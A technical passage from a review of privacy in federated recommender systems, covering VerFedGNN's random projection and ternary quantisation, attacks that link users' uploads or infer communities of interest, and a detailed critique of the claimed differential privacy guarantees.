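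VerFedGNN resists the attack because of two steps unrelated to quantisation. Each company first computes a weighted sum of the embeddings of each customer's items. It then applies random projection, multiplying the table of sums by a matrix of random numbers, and sends only the result. In these experiments, the result had a fifth as many rows as the original table, each a random mixture of all the customers' sums. The recipient knows the random matrix and can reconstruct the table approximately, but by Mai and Pang's formula, the squared error averages about five times the squared size of the table.

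Mai and Pang repeated the attack without random projection, at 50% coverage. On MovieLens-1M, the F1 score was 0.015 without projection and 0.013 with it, so summing the embeddings provides nearly all of the protection. Projection mattered more on BookCrossing, a sparser set of book ratings, where it lowered the F1 score from 0.013 to 0.004. Mai and Pang added projection because summing the embeddings hides less when a customer has rated only one or two of a company's items.

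These low scores partly reflect a weak attacker. To keep the search feasible, Mai and Pang limited it to three items per customer from each company. For a customer with 50 ratings at one company, it could find at most 6% of them, even if the total clearly revealed more. A better search method might well find more, particularly without projection.

### Recognising a participant from one round to the next

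The attack that recovers ratings from two rounds needs two uploads from the same phone. Phones could make their uploads anonymous by sending them through Tor, as McMahan and colleagues suggested, or through a shuffler, a trusted relay that removes the senders' identities and mixes up the order. But an attacker could still match uploads from the same phone because their contents are similar. In plain matrix factorisation, every row a phone sends is a multiple of the user's vector p, and p changes slowly. In the earlier two-film example, p moved from (0.5, 1) to (0.588, 1.036) in one round, and the cosine similarity of those vectors is 0.999. The list of items with non-zero rows also helps to match uploads, because the user's real interactions appear in it every time.

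Most experiments on matching users by their updates have used images and text. In *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning* (2018, revised 2020), also known as *Gradient-Leaks*, Orekondy, Oh and colleagues studied an attacker who already has some of each user's data, such as old public posts. They split each user's data between an anonymous device and one the attacker could identify, and both devices took part in the same federated training. The attacker trained a small neural network on updates from the identified devices to predict which user produced each one, then applied it to updates from the anonymous devices.

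With photographs by 327 Flickr users, the network identified the right person 52% of the time when the attacker had a random sample of that person's photos, and 32% of the time when the attacker's photos were older than those on the anonymous device. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The task closest to a recommender was predicting star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. In that task, the network identified the right reviewer out of 118 in 25% of cases with a random sample and 19% with older reviews, compared with about 0.8% for guessing. The attack worked at every stage of training.

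The attack depends on people having different habits. When Orekondy and colleagues replaced every device's data with random examples from the common pool, the attack on one of the photo datasets did little better than guessing. This suggested mixing public data on a randomly chosen topic into each user's own data as a defence. On the Flickr photos, adding half as many public images as the user already had lowered the attack's score by 75% and did not harm the shared model. Adding random noise to the updates mostly reduced accuracy a lot and gave little privacy.

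An attacker can also link updates without any earlier data. Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Fingerprint Attack*, computed the cosine similarity between every upload in one round and every upload in the next, then chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. With 20 participants training a language model, this correctly grouped all the uploads from ten rounds by participant. It was less accurate with 70 participants, but still far better than chance. The 20 participants were an easy case because each had posts from a single newsgroup topic. All the participants also joined every round. In most federated systems with phones, only a random fraction takes part in each round, so many uploads have no upload from the same user to match in the next.

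*UnlinkableDFL* (2026) describes a system in which participants send updates to each other through an anonymous network. In one test, the recipient had a full update from the first round to compare with later ones. It identified the sender of a complete update 95% to 99% of the time when participants' data differed substantially, and about 44% of the time when their data were nearly alike. Where the data differed most, sending only a tenth of each update lowered the accuracy from 97% to 52%.

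In *IntraShuffler* (2026), a server that compared updates by cosine similarity matched them almost perfectly when there was no protection. Local differential privacy helped only marginally, and shuffling whole messages only partly prevented matching. Noise probably helps so little because independent noise with an average of zero does not change the expected inner product of two updates, and the random errors largely cancel over many thousands of parameters. Matching accuracy fell nearly to chance only when the system shuffled individual parameters among participants, so that the server never received one participant's update in one piece.

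### Finding people with similar tastes

A server can also use similarity to look for a type of person. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems*, call this a community inference attack. The server chooses a set of target items, such as hospitals and clinics in a recommender of places to visit. It runs each user's uploaded model on those items, averages the predicted scores and ranks the users by the result. It scores a running average of each user's models over many rounds to reduce the effect of random variation. The attack takes little computation because the server trains no extra models.

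In a test on Foursquare check-ins, the server singled out three users for whom health-related places made up at least 68% of daily visits, compared with 6.7% for users overall. It could also estimate fairly accurately which hospitals they had visited, which would interest an insurer.

In a more systematic test, Belal and colleagues used each user's own items as the target and had the server look for the 50 users whose items overlapped most with them. When the recommendation model was a close relative of matrix factorisation, the server correctly identified 45% of these users on Foursquare and 57% on both MovieLens-100K and Gowalla, another check-in dataset. Random guessing would find about 5% to 7%, given the sizes of the datasets. Belal and colleagues give slightly lower figures for guessing, which makes the attack look a little stronger. A model that scores places by distance leaked less,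 and the server identified 18% on Foursquare and 32% on Gowalla.

Keeping the user vectors on the phones does not prevent the attack. The server invents a user who likes the target items, trains a vector for that user, and combines it with the item vectors from each phone. Belal and colleagues tested this against Yuan and colleagues' defence, which penalises changes to the item vectors. The server's accuracy was still 39% to 41% on the three datasets, and the defence reduced the recommender's hit rate by 8.5% to 16%. The same kind of defence had made Yuan and colleagues' own membership attack no better than guessing on MovieLens, so a defence can hide which films someone watched from one attack while their updates still reveal what sort of viewer they are. Differential privacy gave a worse trade-off between privacy and hit rate. On MovieLens, even the weak noise of ε = 100 cut the hit rate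 to about a third.

Community inference is easier than membership inference because the answer need not depend on any particular record. A person can belong with the fans of a film series without having rated any of the films. On MovieLens, Belal and colleagues identified communities with 57% accuracy using the direct method and 36% using a simple membership attack. In their survey of membership inference, He and colleagues caution that similar recommendations can come from shared tastes or an item's popularity, so they do not prove that a particular interaction was in the training data. Subset matching can also produce false matches, because two books with much the same readers will have similar vectors and an attacker could easily name the wrong one.

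The attack is weaker when there is no server and users send their models directly to a few others. A single curious user sees only some of the models, at different stages of training, and reached 15% accuracy on MovieLens. Accuracy rose to 45% when a fifth of the users pooled the models they received.

Belal and colleagues consider secure aggregation effective against the attack in federated learning, because the server no longer sees individual models. However, *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) presents a way to separate the summed updates into individual ones by working out which users took part in each round. The server can then attribute what it learns to specific people.

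In VerFedGNN, a company might not need anyone's updates to find communities, because the user embeddings it downloads reflect ratings from every company. The film service could create a few fake users who favour medical books at the bookshop, then look for real customers with similar embeddings. Secure aggregation would not stop this attack, because the film service needs those embeddings to train its own part of the model.

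## How ternary quantisation turns a gradient into three values

The attacks described so far depend on accurate gradients. A company can frustrate them by replacing every number in its gradient with a random one that is right on average. Ternary quantisation does this with only three possible values: −R, 0 and R. The bookshop in the earlier example would treat each number x in its gradient as follows:

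1. It clips x to the range from −C to C. If C is 1, for instance, −3 becomes −1 and 0.6 stays as it is.
2. It takes a scale R that is at least as large as C.
3. It sends R·sign(x) with probability |x|/R and 0 otherwise, with a separate random draw for each number.

Here sign(x) is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. With R = 3, the bookshop would replace 0.6 with 3 a fifth of the time and with 0 otherwise. It would never send −3 for a positive number, and a zero would always stay zero.

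Clipping is needed because |x|/R is a probability and cannot exceed 1. It is also the only step that distorts the gradient on average. *Quantization in Federated Learning* (Ikram, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing C. A high threshold wastes most of the range on a few extreme values, while a low one removes real information. Clipping alone is not a defence and can help an attacker. In the earlier example, matching by cosine similarity missed book B when the victim's row was (−3, −1). Clipping at 1 changes the row to (−1, −1), which matches A + B exactly.

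### The average, the variance and the number of non-zero entries

Write Q for the value sent in place of a clipped number x. Its average is

E[Q] = (|x|/R) · R·sign(x) + (1 − |x|/R) · 0 = |x|·sign(x) = x

so the quantiser adds no bias. For the variance, Q² is R² with probability |x|/R and 0 otherwise, which gives

E[Q²] = (|x|/R) · R² = R|x|

Var(Q) = E[Q²] − (E[Q])² = R|x| − x²

Finally, the i-th entry of the gradient is non-zero after quantisation with probability |x_i|/R. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of non-zero entries:

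Σ_i |x_i| / R

Doubling R therefore halves the expected number of non-zero entries and roughly doubles the variance of small entries. For a small entry such as x = 0.01, with R = 3, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.17, or 17 times the entry. Training can still work because the errors partly cancel, as in randomised response.

No other rule with the same three outputs and the same average has a lower variance. A rule that sometimes sent the wrong sign would have to send the right sign more often to compensate, and both changes add non-zero outputs, which raises the variance. Mai and Pang's convergence analysis uses a cruder bound of R² per number. With R = 3 and clipping at 0.5, which they used, that bound is 9, while the exact formula gives at most 1.25.

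If every number in a table had size 0.1, quantising with R = 3 would turn most of them into zeros. In a table with a row of six numbers for each of the 6,040 MovieLens-1M users, about 1,200 of the 36,240 numbers would be non-zero after quantisation, and 82% of the rows would contain only zeros.

### What an attacker sees

In the earlier example the victim had rated books A and B, and the victim's row was (−1, −1). With C = 1 and R = 3, clipping changes nothing and each entry survives with probability 1/3. The bookshop sends one of four messages:

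| Message | Probability |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4/9 |
| (−3, 0) | 2/9 |
| (0, −3) | 2/9 |
| (−3, −3) | 1/9 |

Each entry averages −3 × (2/9 + 1/9) = −1, its true value. But no single message equals the true row, and nearly half the time the film service receives only zeros, which have no direction to compare.

The bookshop quantises the rows of the fake accounts too. A's row, (−1, 0), arrives as (−3, 0) a third of the time and otherwise as zeros, and B's row behaves in the same way. Without quantisation, A + B was the only set that matched. For A + B to be the only match now, both of the victim's entries and the non-zero entries of A and B must stay non-zero, which has a probability of 1/81. C's row must also arrive with a 3 in its first position. If it arrives as zeros, the film service can't tell A + B from A + B + C, and if it arrives as (0, −3), the film service could mistake C for B.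 The film service therefore gets a unique and correct exact match once in 243 attempts.

That figure is for one round and one account per book. Because the quantiser is right on average, an attacker can remove some of the noise by averaging. A hundred accounts that each rated only book A would have nearly the same gradient, and averaging their quantised rows would give the gradient's first entry to within about 0.14. The victim has only one row per round, so the attacker would have to average the victim's rows over many rounds while the model changes.

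Even one message leaks some information. A −3 proves that the true number was negative. It also proves that the person is an active customer, because a true zero is always sent as zero. If the victim's gradient remained at (−1, −1), the chance of sending only zeros for five rounds in a row would be 1.7%.

### From saving bandwidth to protecting privacy

*TernGrad* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2017) introduced ternary gradients to speed up training across many machines, where communication was the bottleneck. Privacy played no part in the design. TernGrad uses the same random rule, but sets the scale for each layer of the network to the largest absolute value in that layer's gradient. A large scale turns most entries into zeros and makes the few others larger than their original values. To keep the scale small, Wen and colleagues also clipped each gradient at 2.5 times its standard deviation,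 which changed its length by 1.0% to 1.5% and its direction by two or three degrees. The machines then all used the largest of their scales, so that each entry in the average of N machines' gradients could take at most 2N + 1 different values, which kept the server's reply short too.

*QSGD* (Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues, 2016) introduced a more general quantiser at about the same time. Its coarsest form is also ternary and uses the Euclidean length of the gradient as its scale.

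Computing the scale from the data is efficient, but it reveals some of the data. For the gradient (−1, −1), TernGrad's scale would be 1, so both entries would always be kept and the message would be the true gradient. This is an extreme case because the two entries are equally large, but the largest entry in a layer is always kept, and the scale sent with the message gives its exact size. In the earlier example, the phone's gradients were (−0.6, −1.2) for film A and (−0.2, −0.4) for film B. The scale would be 1.2, so the message would always reveal to the server that the user had rated film A and that the second number in its row was exactly −1.2. QSGD's scale is larger than any single entry unless all the others are zero, so its largest entry can be set to zero, but the scale still reveals the exact length of the gradient.

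*A Quantization-based Technique for Privacy Preserving Distributed Learning* (2024) describes the same problem for quantised data records. If the range runs from the smallest value to the largest, those two values always fall into the end bins. The paper's remedy is a range wider than the data. A fixed R achieves this for gradients if the participants choose it without looking at the private data. The attacker then learns only that no number was larger than R, which anyone who knows the settings already knew.

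In *Distributed Additive Encryption and Quantization for Privacy Preserving Federated Deep Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020) kept TernGrad's scale and encrypted it, but sent the pattern of −1s, 0s and 1s unencrypted. They argue that this pattern reveals only part of the gradient's signs. That underestimates the risk when entries are close to the maximum. For example, the pattern for the gradient (−1, −1) would give its exact direction, which is enough to match gradients by cosine similarity.

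In 2022, Wang and Başar's *Quantization enabled Privacy Protection in Decentralized Stochastic Optimization* proposed ternary quantisation as a privacy measure in its own right. Others had used it in distributed training, but Wang and Başar were the first to prove that its randomness gives differential privacy, with a guarantee that depends only on R. They stress that the result requires this randomness.

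The system has no server, and participants send neighbours their current parameters rather than their gradients. Since exact parameters from successive rounds would reveal the gradients, each participant sends only a quantised copy. The learning rate and the weight given to neighbours' messages both shrink over time, which reduces the effect of the noise.

With a fixed R, the noise does not shrink along with the gradients. TernGrad's scale falls as the gradients get smaller during training, but with a fixed R, a gradient a tenth as large produces a tenth as many non-zero entries, each as big as before. This also leaves a gap in Wang and Başar's argument. Their convergence theorems assume that the variance is at most a constant times the squared size of the input, and they state that the ternary quantiser satisfies this. For a fixed R, however, the ratio of the variance to x² is R/|x| − 1,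 which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The gap can probably be closed, because shrinking weights should also damp noise of a constant size.

### Where VerFedGNN uses it

In 2023, Mai and Pang brought Wang and Başar's quantiser to recommendation and applied it directly to gradients. In each round of VerFedGNN, a company updates its private item embeddings with exact gradients, then quantises the gradients of the shared parameters before uploading them.

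The shared parameters are the user embeddings, the matrices that transform vectors in each layer of the graph network, and the weights that combine the layers. Some versions of the network also share other parameters, such as those that set the attention weight of each neighbour. The user embeddings are the most sensitive because their gradient has a separate row for every customer.

Companies quantise only the gradients they upload, and the server sends the updated parameters back at full precision. With only two companies, one could subtract its own contribution from the update, but it would recover only the other's quantised gradient.

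Mai and Pang clip every entry at 0.5, so that no entry can differ by more than 1 between any two gradients. They tried values of R from 2 to 50 and used R = 3 in their main comparison. With R = 3, the row (−1, −1) is clipped to (−0.5, −0.5) before quantisation. Each entry then stays nonzero with probability 1/6, and the row is sent as (0, 0) 69% of the time.

They give two reasons for preferring ternary quantisation to the usual Laplace or Gaussian noise. One is that adding enough noise to every entry for differential privacy can badly distort the gradient's direction, whereas the quantiser never reverses a sign. The amount of noise required depends on how much the gradient can change between neighbouring inputs, which can be a lot when there are many parameters.

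Laplace noise with a scale of 1, which gives ε = 1 if neighbouring gradients differ by at most 1 in total, has a variance of 2 for every gradient entry. Ternary quantisation with R = 3 has the same variance for an entry of −1, but only 0.29 for an entry of 0.1, whose sign the Laplace noise reverses 45% of the time. The quantiser therefore does much less damage to a gradient made up mostly of small numbers. It can still change the direction considerably. For example, it can turn (−1, −1) into (−3, 0), which points 45 degrees away. Mai and Pang value the fact that quantisation never flips a sign, but this also weakens privacy because an attacker can trust the sign of every non-zero entry.

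Their other reason for using ternary quantisation is that it makes the upload smaller. The gradient for the user embeddings grows with the number of customers, but after quantisation a company needs to send only the positions and signs of the non-zero entries. Laplace or Gaussian noise makes almost every entry non-zero, so the company has to send the whole gradient. This is wasteful but, unlike ternary quantisation, it hides which customers are inactive.

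### Other ways to use fewer bits

Most quantisation in federated learning is simpler than ternary quantisation and has nothing to do with privacy. Ikram and colleagues describe a common 8-bit scheme, which divides the range between the smallest and largest values into 255 equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest one. Some systems keep 16 bits for the parts of a model that are sensitive to rounding. Rounding to the nearest step is deterministic, meaning the same number always gives the same output. For numbers between −1 and 1, an 8-bit value is within 0.004 of the original, so an attacker who compares gradients would hardly notice the difference.

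Deterministic rounding to three values would hide more, but it would ruin training. Rounding −1 to the nearest of −3, 0 and 3 always gives 0, so the model would never learn from that entry.

One-bit methods send only the sign of each number. In *signSGD* (2018), every machine sends its signs, and the server sends back the majority sign for each parameter. An older method, 1BitSGD, multiplies the signs by an average computed from the gradient. It also stores the rounding error on the machine and adds it to the next gradient, so the errors don't build up. Signs hide the entries' sizes, but without randomness the victim's row would produce two minus signs in every round, and someone who rated the same books similarly would usually produce the same pattern.

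*Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoff with f-Differential Privacy* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2023) analyses a randomised version of the sign. For an entry x, it sends a plus with probability (A + x)/2A and a minus otherwise, where A is a fixed number larger than any entry. If the server multiplies the sign it receives by A, the average is again x. The variance is A² − x², which is much higher than for the ternary quantiser when x is small. In return, the output can have the wrong sign. An entry of zero becomes a plus or a minus with equal probability, so an inactive customer's row would look much like anyone else's.

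Stochastic rounding extends the ternary idea to more levels. It finds the two levels on either side of x and picks one at random, with the nearer one more likely, so that the average is x. The variance is the product of the distances from x to the two levels. With levels at 0 and R, this is |x|(R − |x|), the same formula as in the ternary case. *sqSGD* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses K equally spaced levels between −U and U, where U bounds every gradient entry throughout training. Its quantiser is ternary when K is 3 and a randomised sign when K is 2. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023) clips to a fixed threshold, then uses one bit for the sign and the remaining b − 1 bits for the size, which also gives three values when b is 2.

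The table below compares what the server would receive for an entry of −1, with the range of possible values fixed at −3 to 3.

| Method | Value received | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit deterministic rounding | always the same value, within 0.012 of −1 | 0 |
| Deterministic rounding to −3, 0 or 3 | always 0 | 0 |
| Plain sign | always a minus | 0 |
| Randomised sign, multiplied by 3 | −3 with probability 2/3, 3 with probability 1/3 | 8 |
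| Ternary quantisation | −3 with probability 1/3, 0 with probability 2/3 | 2 |
| 4-bit stochastic rounding (one bit for the sign) | −1.29 with probability 1/3, −0.86 with probability 2/3 | 0.04 |

Training with 4 bits is much less noisy than with ternary values, but the server learns each number to within 0.43. Hiding a number therefore requires widely spaced levels as well as randomness. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) points out that earlier stochastic quantisers set their probabilities without any privacy guarantee. Its method sets the probabilities to meet a given ε, whereas Feng and colleagues round first and then randomise the result again.

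## What the privacy guarantee says and where it stops

VerFedGNN's privacy guarantee comes from a theorem that Wang and Başar proved in 2022: in each round, ternary quantisation with scale R is (0, 1/R)-differentially private. Mai and Pang cite that proof and apply the theorem to the gradients that companies upload. Since ε is zero, the factor e^ε in the definition equals 1, which leaves

P(Q(x) ∈ S) ≤ P(Q(x′) ∈ S) + 1/R

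Here Q(x) is the message that the bookshop sends when its gradient is x, S is any set of possible messages, and x and x′ are neighbouring gradients, whose entries differ by at most 1 in total:

|x_1 − x′_1| + |x_2 − x′_2| + … + |x_d − x′_d| ≤ 1

With R = 3, swapping a gradient for its neighbour changes the probability of any set of messages by at most a third.

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) expresses such guarantees as a lower limit on an attacker's error rates. Suppose the film service knows that the bookshop's gradient is either x or x′ and has to decide which from the message. It can choose x′ when the truth is x, or x when the truth is x′. If ε is zero, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least 1 − δ, which is 2/3 when R = 3. If both gradients were equally likely beforehand, the film service will guess correctly at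 most 67% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignores the message.

### The proof

A single entry is x in one gradient and x′ in the other. If both have the same sign, the probability of a non-zero output is |x|/R for x and |x′|/R for x′. These probabilities differ by |x − x′|/R, and so do the probabilities of a zero.

If x is positive and x′ is negative, the output R has probability x/R under the first gradient and never occurs under the second, while −R never occurs under the first and has probability |x′|/R under the second. The probabilities of outputting 0 differ by less than the larger of x/R and |x′|/R. Since |x − x′| = x + |x′| in this case, none of these three differences exceeds |x − x′|/R.

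That covers sets with one output. A set of two outputs adds nothing new, because its probability is 1 minus the probability of the third output.

Wang and Başar's written proof stops at this point. They argue that the quantiser draws each entry independently, so it is enough to consider the entries one at a time. This is not enough against an attacker who reads the whole message, but a short extra argument completes the proof:

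1. Start from x and replace its first entry with that of x′, then the second, and so on until the whole gradient has become x′.
2. At each step only one entry changes. Whatever the other entries of the message turn out to be, the probability that the message falls in S changes by at most |x_i − x′_i|/R.
3. Add up the steps. The total change is at most (|x_1 − x′_1| + … + |x_d − x′_d|)/R, which is at most 1/R for neighbouring gradients.

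Zhang, Kui and colleagues (2026) add up the entries in this way for a related quantiser in *Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization*. The same sum applies to gradients that are further apart. If their entries differ by t in total, δ is at most t/R, so the bound gives no privacy guarantee once t reaches R.

The bound of 1/R can't be improved. If x and x′ differ only in one entry, which is 0 in x and 1 in x′, a non-zero output in that position has probability 0 under x and exactly 1/R under x′.

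The proof also requires R to be at least as large as every entry. In Wang and Başar's system the participants quantise their parameters, and Zhang and colleagues object that a limit on these is hard to guarantee in practice. *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games* (2026) raises a similar objection. This problem does not affect VerFedGNN, because the companies clip their gradients before quantising them.

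### Why the choice of norm matters

A norm measures the size of a vector, and here it measures how far apart two gradients are. The proof above uses the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Wang and Başar remark that the same guarantee holds for a family of other norms, and Mai and Pang repeat this. The family includes Euclidean distance and, at its extreme, the largest difference in any single entry.

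Mai and Pang rely on the last definition. Under it, their clipping at 0.5 makes every possible pair of gradients neighbours, so the guarantee would be very strong if δ were still 1/R.

All these norms give the same value for a single entry, so the entry-by-entry argument works with any of them. That is probably where the remark came from. But for a whole message, the sum in step 3 can be much larger than 1.

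Take a customer's row of six numbers, the length Mai and Pang used, and suppose it contains either six entries of 0.5 or six of −0.5. The largest difference is 1, but the total is 6. The quantiser never reverses a sign, so a single non-zero entry tells the film service which row it is looking at. The message gives nothing away only if all the entries come out as zero. For d entries, the gap between the two distributions is

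1 − (1 − 0.5/R)^d

With R = 3 and d = 6, this is 0.67, twice the promised 0.33. The film service could guess correctly 83% of the time.

| Entries that differ | Largest gap at R = 3 | Best success rate for a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.67 | 83% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 94% |
| 36 | 0.999 | 99.9% |

The privacy guarantee holds for one or two entries because of the clipping, but fails for three or more. One layer of the graph network needs a six-by-six matrix, which has 36 entries, to transform embeddings of length six.

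Euclidean distance also fails, though by less. If six entries are all 0 in one gradient and all 0.41 in the other, the Euclidean distance between the gradients is 1 and the gap is 0.58.

There are two simple ways to make the 1/3 guarantee hold for a six-number row. One is to raise R to about 7.7. The other is to keep R = 3 and shrink each row until its absolute values add up to at most 0.5, so that two versions of it can't differ by more than 1 in total. The entries could then average no more than 0.083 in absolute value, which would leave much less signal for training.

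Mai and Pang interpret the guarantee to mean that the probability of each individual message changes by at most 1/R. This hides the problem, because the definition covers every set of messages. The difference is large when there are many possible messages. Suppose a company sent its exact gradient followed by a random number from 1 to 1,000. No single message would have a probability above 0.001, so the condition on individual messages would hold with δ = 0.001, even though anyone could read the gradient.

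### From gradients to ratings

The theorem compares gradients, so using it to protect customers' ratings requires working out how far a single rating can move the gradient. For their system, Zhang and colleagues treat two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one data point, calculate the most that this difference can change a message, and set the quantiser accordingly.

Mai and Pang give no such calculation for VerFedGNN, but clipping provides a crude limit. If a customer's only rating at the bookshop turns a row of zeros into six entries of 0.5, the total change is 3, so the bound on δ at R = 3 is 1, the largest value δ can take. The true gap is again 0.67, since only an all-zero message leaves any doubt. Most ratings will change the row by less than 3. In a graph network, however, one rating also affects the gradients of the network's matrices and the gradients of other people who rated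 the same book, and all these changes count towards the total.

The theorem also doesn't cover the compressed sums of item embeddings that the companies send one another. Mai and Pang prove that the recipient of these sums can't solve for the exact value of any number, because random projection leaves it with fewer equations than unknowns. The result requires the projection to remove at least about half the rows, and they removed four fifths. This guarantee is much weaker than differential privacy, since a recipient who can't determine a number exactly might still estimate it well enough to tell two customers apart.

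### What a δ of one third allows

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn that even a δ of about one over the number of people in the data is dangerous, because a procedure can satisfy differential privacy at that level while publishing a few people's complete records. For the 6,040 users of MovieLens-1M, that δ would be about 0.00017. VerFedGNN's δ of 1/3 is about 2,000 times as large.

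The guarantee would permit a bookshop to publish each customer's entire history with probability 1/3, independently of the others, and otherwise publish nothing about them. This scheme is (0, 1/3)-differentially private if neighbouring datasets differ in one customer's history. It would expose about 2,000 of the 6,040 customers in the first round.

A large δ is not always this bad. The coin procedure for embarrassing questions has δ = 1/2 when ε is zero, but it never reveals anyone's true answer with certainty, because either answer is possible whatever the truth. With a large enough ε, its δ is therefore zero.

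Ternary quantisation can't reduce δ by allowing a larger ε. Jin and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is (0, c/R)-differentially private for entries of size up to c, and they described the guarantee as perfect privacy when the output is zero and none when it is non-zero. In the worst case, where the entry is either c or −c, a zero is equally likely under both, but a non-zero output reveals which one it is. The output R has probability zero when the entry is −c, and multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so δ must be at least c/R however large ε is. With entries clipped at 0.5 and R = 3, δ is 1/6 for each entry.

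Wang and Başar present their guarantee as stronger than the usual kind because (0, δ) is stricter than (ε, δ) for the same δ. This is correct, since a positive ε only makes the right-hand side of the inequality larger. But the comparison holds δ fixed, and people normally accept a positive ε to make δ tiny or zero.

Mai and Pang's accuracy tests used ternary quantisation at R = 3 and Laplace noise at ε = 1. If an entry is either 0 or 1, an attacker can guess it correctly 67% of the time from the ternary output and 70% of the time from the Laplace output, so ternary quantisation is slightly more private by this measure. But Laplace noise never shifts the odds between 0 and 1 by more than a factor of 2.7, whereas the ternary output reveals an entry of 1 with certainty a third of the time. On average, an attacker does about equally well against both, but customers whose entries are revealed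 are much worse off with ternary quantisation.

Doubling R only halves δ. At R = 50, the largest value Mai and Pang tried, δ is 0.02, which is still about 120 times 1/n, where n is the number of users in MovieLens-1M.

### What happens over several rounds

A company uploads a new gradient in every round it joins, and each gradient is computed from the same ratings. The standard rule, which Kairouz and colleagues take from earlier work, adds up the leaks, so k messages that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are (kε, kδ)-differentially private together. With δ = 1/3, the total δ is 1 or more from the third round on, which permits anything, including sending the raw gradient.

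The sum is somewhat pessimistic. Kairouz and colleagues also derived the exact worst case, which for ε = 0 is

1 − (1 − δ)^k

| Rounds | R = 3: sum | R = 3: exact | R = 50: sum | R = 50: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.87 |

The ternary quantiser does leak this much if an entry is 0 in one gradient and 1 in the other throughout training. The film service waits for a non-zero output. If the entry is 1, the chance that none has arrived after k rounds is (1 − 1/R)^k. With the six clipped entries from the norm example, the gap is 0.67 after one round and 0.96 after three.

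Wang and Başar state that their theorem covers one round, and they cite Kairouz and colleagues for the claim that the cumulative loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. At R = 50, that would give a cumulative loss of 0.2 after 100 rounds, but the exact figure is 0.87. The discrepancy arises because the square root applies only to ε. Leaks measured by ε partly cancel, because some messages are evidence for the true gradient and others are evidence against it. But once a non-zero output has ruled out a gradient, no later message can make that gradient possible again. The square-root formula therefore still contains the full kδ, and the square root has no effect when ε is zero.

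Zhang and colleagues make a stronger version of the same criticism. They say that as the number of rounds grows, Wang and Başar's method degenerates to (0, 1)-differential privacy, which they call equivalent to outputting the sensitive information directly. Both their paper and *Dual Privacy Guarantees* use settings that keep the sum of the δs finite over an unlimited number of rounds.

Only rounds in which a company uploads count towards the total. At the lowest participation rate Mai and Pang tested, 20%, a company would take about 15 rounds to make three uploads. They also suggest updating only a twentieth of the users in each round to save communication. If those users were chosen without regard to their ratings, each user's own row would leak about 20 times more slowly.

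### A zero never becomes non-zero

The quantiser always sends a zero as zero, so a single non-zero entry reveals an active customer in the vertical setting. In the horizontal setting, it proves that the phone trained on the corresponding film.

Suppose a phone uploads a gradient of 64 numbers for a film, each of size 0.05. With R = 3, each number has only a 1.7% chance of staying non-zero, which sounds safe. But the chance that at least one of them does is

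1 − (1 − 0.05/3)^64 = 0.66

In a single round, the server has a 66% chance of learning that the phone trained on the film, and after five rounds the chance is 99.5%. It doesn't need to know the model or do any calculation. Shorter rows take more rounds to reveal this. With six entries of the same size, the chance is about 10% in one round and 95% after 30.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 64 entries of 0.05 add up to 3.2, so the row is not a neighbour of an all-zero row. If each entry were 1/64, for a total of 1, at least one would be quantised to a non-zero value in 28% of rounds, just inside the limit of 1/3.

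All-zero rows also give the server information. If a film's 64-number row would normally contain entries of about 0.05 but stays at zero for five rounds, the phone almost certainly did not train on that film.

In VerFedGNN, the rows of inactive customers should be exactly zero. The loss includes a penalty that keeps user embeddings short, which would give every customer a small gradient, but in Mai and Pang's analysis the server applies the penalty. Even if each company added the penalty to its own gradients, it would do little to hide which customers were inactive. With 6,040 users, the penalty contributes about 0.0003 to the gradient for an embedding entry of 1, and the quantiser would turn that into a non-zero output about once in 9,000 rounds. An attacker could therefore treat any non-zero entry as a sign of real activity and seldom be wrong.

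Negative examples offer better protection on phones, since a non-zero entry may then belong to a film the user never watched. This protection is still gradually lost if the phone draws new negative examples each round, but quantisation slows the loss because each upload omits some of the real interactions.

Gradients shrink during training, so non-zero entries become rarer and the early rounds leak the most. A customer whose ratings the model predicts well from the start might go unnoticed for a long time.

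### Averaging away the noise

An attacker who wants the size of a gradient entry as well as its presence can average the outputs over many rounds. This works because the quantiser is unbiased, which Wang and Başar's convergence proof requires. If x stays the same for T rounds, the average of the outputs is centred on x and has a standard error of

√((R|x| − x²) / T)

For x = 0.2 and R = 3, one output has a standard deviation of 0.75, and after 100 rounds the standard error of the average is 0.075. The attacker then knows that the entry is probably between 0.05 and 0.35. A larger scale delays this:

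| Rounds | R = 3 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to R. An attacker who simply takes the message as an estimate of the gradient has a squared error of R|x| − x² per entry, which grows only linearly with R. Going from R = 3 to R = 30 multiplies this error by about 10. Mai and Pang derive a lower limit on an attacker's squared error that grows with 1/δ², and therefore with R², so the same change would multiply the limit by 100. Their derivation wrongly treats the probability of each message as constant, when non-zero outputs become rarer as R grows.

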